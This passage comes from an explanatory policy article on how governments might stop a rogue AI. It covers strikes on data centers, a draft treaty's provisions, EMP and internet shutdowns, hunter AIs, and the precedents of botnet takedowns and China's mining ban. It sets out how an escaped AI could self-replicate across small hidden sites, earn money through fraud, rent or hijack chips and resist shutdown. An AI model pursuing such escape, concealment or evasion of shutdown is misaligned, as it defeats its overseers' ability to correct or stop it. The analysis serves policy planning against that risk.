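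SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, argues that data centers should not be lawful targets at all. Governments seem unlikely to agree. SMEX cites reports that American and Israeli forces hit at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

#### Buildings with civilian customers

Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel treat a building they cannot attack in parts as a single military objective, so they do not count damage to civilian servers inside it as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks this damage does count. On that view, an attacker must also consider less destructive methods, such as hacking the relevant servers or hitting only one part of the building.

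Harm outside the building counts on either view if the attacker could foresee it and it leads to injury, death or physical damage. If a hospital lost its records and patients died, the attacker would have to weigh those deaths, but not the annoyance of people who could not open their banking apps. An attacker often cannot foresee such effects, because outsiders rarely know which services a data center runs.

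The advantage of a strike also shrinks if the enemy has backups elsewhere. Just Security makes this point about military data, and it applies even more strongly to a rogue AI. Destroying its only copy might justify considerable damage, but destroying one of fifty would justify much less, unless the building held most of the AI's computing power.

It is unclear whether a rogue AI that serves no army takes part in "military action", but a strike on it would probably still start an armed conflict with the host. Just Security concludes that Iran began an armed conflict with the Emirates and Bahrain when it bombed sites there that were not American bases. A government that bombed a data center without the host's consent would be in much the same position, even if it said it was targeting only the AI.

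### What the draft treaty says about force

The proposed treaty would allow force against countries that never joined it. Article XII would let members take "Protective Actions", which could include hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member would need credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the treaty, was developing or deploying superintelligence, or was about to. It would normally have to try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first, but could skip these steps in an emergency.

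The draft bases this on Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argues that self-defense against superintelligence may have to be pre-emptive. It cites as precedents the cyberattack, discovered in 2010, on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that governments have used force to stop dangerous technology, but they are weaker evidence that the force was lawful, because each action was either secret or heavily disputed.

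Members would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate. Under ordinary treaty law, they could not waive the rights of a country outside the treaty, so that country could still call the strike an act of war and respond.

A member that left the agreement would still be open to attack if it worked on superintelligence. Before leaving, it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips.

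The draft treaty requires the attacker to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The governing council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would review each action. The draft also forbids regime change, permanent occupation and annexation. These limits would make the treaty easier to accept, but they would rule out what the United States did in Afghanistan, where the camps closed after the host government fell. If a determined host kept rebuilding, members could only strike or seize the hardware again.

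Article XII might not cover every rogue AI, because it deals with efforts to develop or deploy superintelligence. An escaped model of ordinary ability would not obviously qualify, however much damage it did.

### What could the host do in return?

The Taliban had no aircraft or missiles that could reach the United States. Bin Laden could retaliate for them, and CIA planners had worried that his followers might take Americans in Kandahar hostage after a raid. But because the Taliban themselves were weak, the 1998 strike carried fairly little military risk, apart from the risk created by the missiles' route.

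The missiles had to cross Pakistan, which, like India, had tested nuclear weapons three months earlier. The Pentagon sent its second most senior officer to meet Pakistan's army chief and assure him that the missiles were not Indian.

Nuclear weapons also protected Pakistan from economic pressure. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, thought the only sanctions left would have bankrupted the country and feared "total chaos" in a nuclear-armed state with many Islamic radicals.

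A host without nuclear weapons can still hurt an attacker. Iran responded to American and Israeli attacks within days by striking data centers in other countries. One expert quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) said such strikes signal how damaging a direct conflict would be. Others said that data centers in the United States were also vulnerable, and that the Pentagon had little spare capacity to replace any it lost. In late 2025, companies were building or planning nearly 3,000 more data centers in the United States, which would have more to lose than any other country if bombing them became normal.

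The fighting could also spread to neutral countries. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that an army's cloud services may run partly in neutral states. An enemy trying to cut them off might feel compelled to strike there too.

The most dangerous case is a host with its own nuclear weapons, which is plausible because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China. A missile aimed at a Chinese data center could look like the start of a wider war, especially if Chinese forces used the same building. Warning Beijing first would reduce that danger but also give the AI time to copy itself.

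Force is therefore hardest to use in the countries with the most compute. A nuclear-armed government would usually have its own reasons to remove a rogue AI, as well as the police and engineers to do it. An outside government could share its evidence and ask the host to disconnect the building. If the host refused because it wanted to keep the AI, the outside government would probably have to settle for cutting the site's foreign network links and blocking shipments of new chips to it.

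## What can force do against hardware scattered across many countries?

A rogue AI might not need a government to protect it. If it ran on small sets of chips in dozens of countries, most of their governments would probably want to switch it off but wouldn't know where it was. A hundred copies of Kimi K3, on 32 H100s each, would need 3,200 chips and draw about 3.2 megawatts. That much hardware would fill a small data center, but it could be spread across a hundred addresses, each of which might look like an ordinary business from outside.

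### The argument that nobody could shut it down

The best-known version of this argument is *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024), from the evaluation group METR, which finds no decisive barrier to AI agents multiplying on a large scale outside human control. It concludes that competent agents, spread over many small sets of chips, could probably keep most of their sites hidden, which would make a complete shutdown impractical.

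That conclusion rests on several assumptions. The weights have to get out, through theft, escape or publication by the developer. The agents have to earn money and find someone who will sell them computing. They also have to be good enough at security to stay hidden from determined investigators.

METR estimated that agents with 5 per cent of the market in one common type of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At the price Hyperstack paid to run Kimi K3, $200 million a year would rent about 11,000 H100s, enough to run about 360 copies of the model. That would be a large criminal enterprise, but it would use far less than 0.1 per cent of the world's AI chips.

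A complete shutdown would also require authority over every copy in a self-copying population of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that no one has this authority, because each organisation governs only its own agents. Copies that a company thought it had retired might keep running, and their actions could still be traced to that company.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, made a similar point to Ortutay. He said that if an AI were running on outside hardware, its developer couldn't shut it down: "They can't unplug you." The hardware's owner still could, so when there are many small sites, the hard part is finding the owners.

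### What has changed since 2024?

AI systems have become better at copying themselves. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud machines. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that models could copy themselves to other machines without human help, and warned that there would be "no single off switch" once they began to spread. Both findings may be right, since breaking into a machine and renting one are different skills, but an AI that can break into machines has less need to rent them.

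Now that anyone can download models as strong as Kimi K3, it is also easier to assume that weights will get out. Even when a developer keeps a model private, proving that every copy is gone is an unsolved problem, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), partly because ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, thinks that shutting down a dangerous self-copying model could be "extraordinarily difficult".

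Many security specialists are more sceptical, at least about Amodei's forecast that a botnet of AI agents might take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collects reactions to the forecast. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify thought a complete takeover nearly impossible because the internet is made up of so many different networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, replied in effect that agents would not need to take over everything, since compromising a few widely used software providers would have worldwide effects.

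Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that a swarm of AI agents has a weakness that ordinary botnets lack. A botnet costs its operators little to run once they have hijacked the devices, while AI agents need models and compute. A company can cut off agents that use its model, and someone has to pay for the chips to run an open one. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The constraint would be weaker if the AI could hijack suitable chips instead of renting them, but there are far fewer such chips than badly protected cameras.

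Much of this disagreement is about how much harm the agents could do. Whether anyone could remove them all is a separate question, because an AI could be nearly impossible to eradicate and still be too small to take over anything.

### Insurgents and hacker networks

People who expect a shutdown to fail sometimes compare rogue AI agents to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have often survived years of heavy pressure. The agents might work as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, and governments would have to find every one. People who make this argument do not expect such agents to get more than a few per cent of the world's chips or to compete with a large AI company. They also accept that an AI would need much more than the ability to survive to threaten a whole society.

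Sceptics reply that an AI in hiding would have to keep defending itself with far less hardware than the companies whose models it was competing with. The more work it did, the more traces it would leave. Governments may be unable to prevent the crimes that bring in its money, but they might make it much harder to spend that money on compute. Supporters answer that this would require checks worldwide on who buys or rents even a single eight-chip server, and that some countries might keep their rules loose to attract business.

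Another objection is economic. An AI that supports itself by honest work has to earn more than its chips cost. If thousands of companies offer similar models, competition should push the price of that work down towards the cost of running them, and an AI with the added expense of hiding would lose money. It could turn to crime, but that would give the police more reason to look for it.

The supply of chips should tighten over time because so few factories make them, and both sides largely accept this. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searching for hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail as sites get smaller, while tracking new chips should keep working. If an AI held 1 per cent of the world's compute and got none of the new chips while the total grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, its share would fall to 0.4 per cent after one year and 0.06 per cent after three.

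As the rogue AI's share of compute shrank, the defenders could run ever more AI systems of their own against it. But the rogue AI would keep its original chips until they broke, and might get more out of them as algorithms improved. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Those estimates concern training, but a rogue AI could also benefit from other people's progress by using new open models as they appeared.

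Investigators would have one advantage against an AI that they lack against insurgents. A captured insurgent knows only part of what the group is doing and may refuse to talk. If police seized a working copy of an AI, they could probably run it many times in a closed laboratory to study how it behaved, and the other copies would behave in much the same way.

The insurgency argument is convincing for a few surviving copies of a rogue AI, but much less so for thousands. An insurgent group can grow by persuading people to join, while a rogue AI would need another set of expensive chips for every few dozen tasks it ran at once.

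### RAND's three options

Vermeer looked for measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice. Vermeer left out strikes on power stations and data centers because they seemed too hard to carry out worldwide, but suggests that later work might look at them again. Destroying the hundred copies of Kimi K3, for example, might take a hundred strikes in thirty countries, on buildings with other people nearby, and the attacker would first need all hundred addresses.

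#### Nuclear pulses from space

A nuclear weapon that explodes above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. The pulse can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a conductor one centimetre long. Past a certain size, a bigger bomb does little to strengthen the pulse.

The strongest part of the pulse covers a fairly small area. To produce it, the weapon has to explode less than about 100 kilometres up, and Vermeer estimates that only some 100,000 square kilometres beneath it, roughly the size of Iceland, would get more than three-quarters of the peak. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Covering a tenth of it would therefore take

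15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations.

Covering all of it would take 1,500 explosions, close to the 1,550 deployed long-range warheads that New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side. The explosions would also have to be spaced out so the atmosphere could recover between them. Nobody knows how long that would take, and an AI could react during the gaps.

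The damage the pulse would do is also uncertain. Many data centers are windowless buildings with metal siding, which weaken the field inside about tenfold, so the 500 volts would become about 50. Barnett adds that some data centers have shielding designed for such a pulse. The electricity grid is more exposed, and losing it might stop the AI's chips, but people would also lose power while trying to deal with the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them and fire back.

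Vermeer thinks the United States probably has enough weapons to cover a short list of known sites, such as one country's data centers. But if officials had such a list, they could cut power to those buildings instead. An electromagnetic pulse would make sense only when nobody knew where the AI was, and then it would have to cover an enormous area to be useful.

#### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop an AI from copying itself further and keep its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet.

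Governments could target routing, the system networks use to share which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of those companies are probably outside the United States, and other networks' automatic safeguards might undo the change.

The domain name system, which turns names such as those of websites into numerical addresses, is a somewhat easier target. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine have their headquarters in American territory, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If the root servers stopped, most lookups would probably fail about a day later, once the copies on other machines had expired. But names exist mainly for people's convenience, and an AI might manage without them.

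Physically disconnecting the internet would be the most thorough option and the hardest to carry out. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Some traffic would still travel by satellite and over large companies' private links.

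Even if any of this succeeded, the copies already running would continue. People would have to find and remove them without the internet, while the same outage disrupted hospitals, banks and traffic systems. A short shutdown might still be justified if the AI was spreading fast and investigators were ready to use the time. Vermeer stresses planning with other countries beforehand, which would make smaller, regional disconnections possible.

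#### AI tools to hunt the rogue

Vermeer thinks the remaining option is more promising, though very speculative. One version, "digital vermin", would be software that spreads from machine to machine and uses up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would look for the rogue AI and delete it.

An AI built to hunt a rogue AI would have a large advantage in hardware, because governments could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI would have to use whatever it could get. But the hunter's makers would want to limit what it could do, and the rogue AI would have no such limits. If the limits failed, governments might have a second rogue AI to hunt.

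Either tool would have to enter private computers in many countries, usually without the owners' permission. Digital vermin would be especially unwelcome because it would deny the machines to their owners as well as to the AI. A hunter that deleted only the rogue AI's files would be easier to justify, and police have already done something like it with much simpler software.

### How well have botnet takedowns worked?

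Emotet was one of the most damaging botnets of its time. It spread mainly through infected email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. The US Justice Department counted about 1.6 million infected computers in the months before January 2021. That month, police from eight countries, working through Europol, took over Emotet's servers, and infected computers began to contact machines the police controlled. German police used that connection to send the computers a file that removed Emotet on 25 April.

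In November 2021, researchers saw a new version of Emotet spreading with the help of another botnet, TrickBot. Police had not caught everyone behind the original, and whoever still had the code could start again. The new version was much smaller. By March 2022, Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, had counted about 130,000 infected computers, 8 per cent of the earlier figure, though the two counts used different methods.

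The takedown did not eliminate Emotet, but it stopped most of the harm for about ten months and left the operators with far less when they came back. Police have kept using the approach. DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article about Amodei's warning, describes a joint American, German and Canadian operation in March 2026 against four botnets. The botnets had infected more than three million devices in total, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, and customers had used the botnets for hundreds of thousands of attacks.

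A rogue AI would be harder to take down than Emotet in one respect, because its copies could each decide what to do and there might be no central server to seize. Emotet's infected computers took commands from central servers, so whoever held the servers controlled the infected computers too. Copies of an AI would also have no reason to accept a file from the police that deleted them.

In other ways it would be easier. A router or a camera can serve in an ordinary botnet but is far too weak to run a model like Kimi K3, so most of those three million devices would be useless to a rogue AI. The machines it could use are expensive, and many belong to companies with staff who monitor their use. An owner who might ignore an infected camera for years would probably notice if a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars was always busy.

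With Emotet, police could at least try to arrest everyone who still had the code. But thousands of people may lawfully have the weights of an open model, and arresting them would make no sense.

### What did China's ban on Bitcoin mining achieve?

Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for denying people the use of hardware itself. Miners earn new bitcoins by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, day and night. In the spring of 2021, China hosted nearly half of the world's mining. In May its government announced a crackdown, and over the next few weeks provincial officials closed mines and cut off their electricity. A nationwide ban followed in September.

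The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share from data supplied by mining pools, which combine the work of many miners.

| Month | China's share of mining | United States' share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | 17% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35% |
| January 2022 | 21% | 38% |

Worldwide mining fell by more than a third within weeks, so the crackdown clearly shut down a great deal of hardware. By the end of the year mining had recovered, partly because miners had shipped machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere.

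The zero for August is misleading. The Cambridge researchers thought that some Chinese miners had probably never stopped, but had hidden their locations until the danger seemed to have passed. The later figure is uncertain for the same reason. If it is roughly right, China had about half as much mining in January 2022 as before the crackdown.

China had nearly everything an attacker would lack abroad. It controlled the police and the electricity companies, and could enter buildings without anyone's permission. If a worldwide crackdown worked equally well against a rogue AI with 3,000 copies, about 1,500 would be left.

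The mining figures may make the task look harder than it would be. Miners could take their machines to the many other countries where mining was legal, but few governments would knowingly welcome a rogue AI. Chinese officials would also presumably have searched much harder for something they thought might kill people than for a nuisance to their financial system and energy policy.

In other respects a rogue AI would be a harder target than miners. Miners needed weeks or months to move their machines abroad, while an AI's weights can reach a prepared site in under an hour. Mining is barely profitable without cheap electricity, so it tends to happen at large sites near power stations. An AI that did valuable work could pay ordinary electricity prices and run in an ordinary building.

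Anyone can estimate the total amount of Bitcoin mining from how quickly miners solve the network's puzzles. Nothing similar exists for a rogue AI. Officials could count the copies they had removed, but they would not know how many remained or when it was safe to stop looking.

China's crackdown began after mining machines had already spread across the country. Governments can still act earlier with AI chips, because most AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centers. Barnett recommends keeping it there by limiting direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing from large cloud companies instead, and by requiring new chips to verify their location before they will work. These measures would do little about chips already sold, and Barnett warns that a wide spread of hardware might be practically impossible to reverse.
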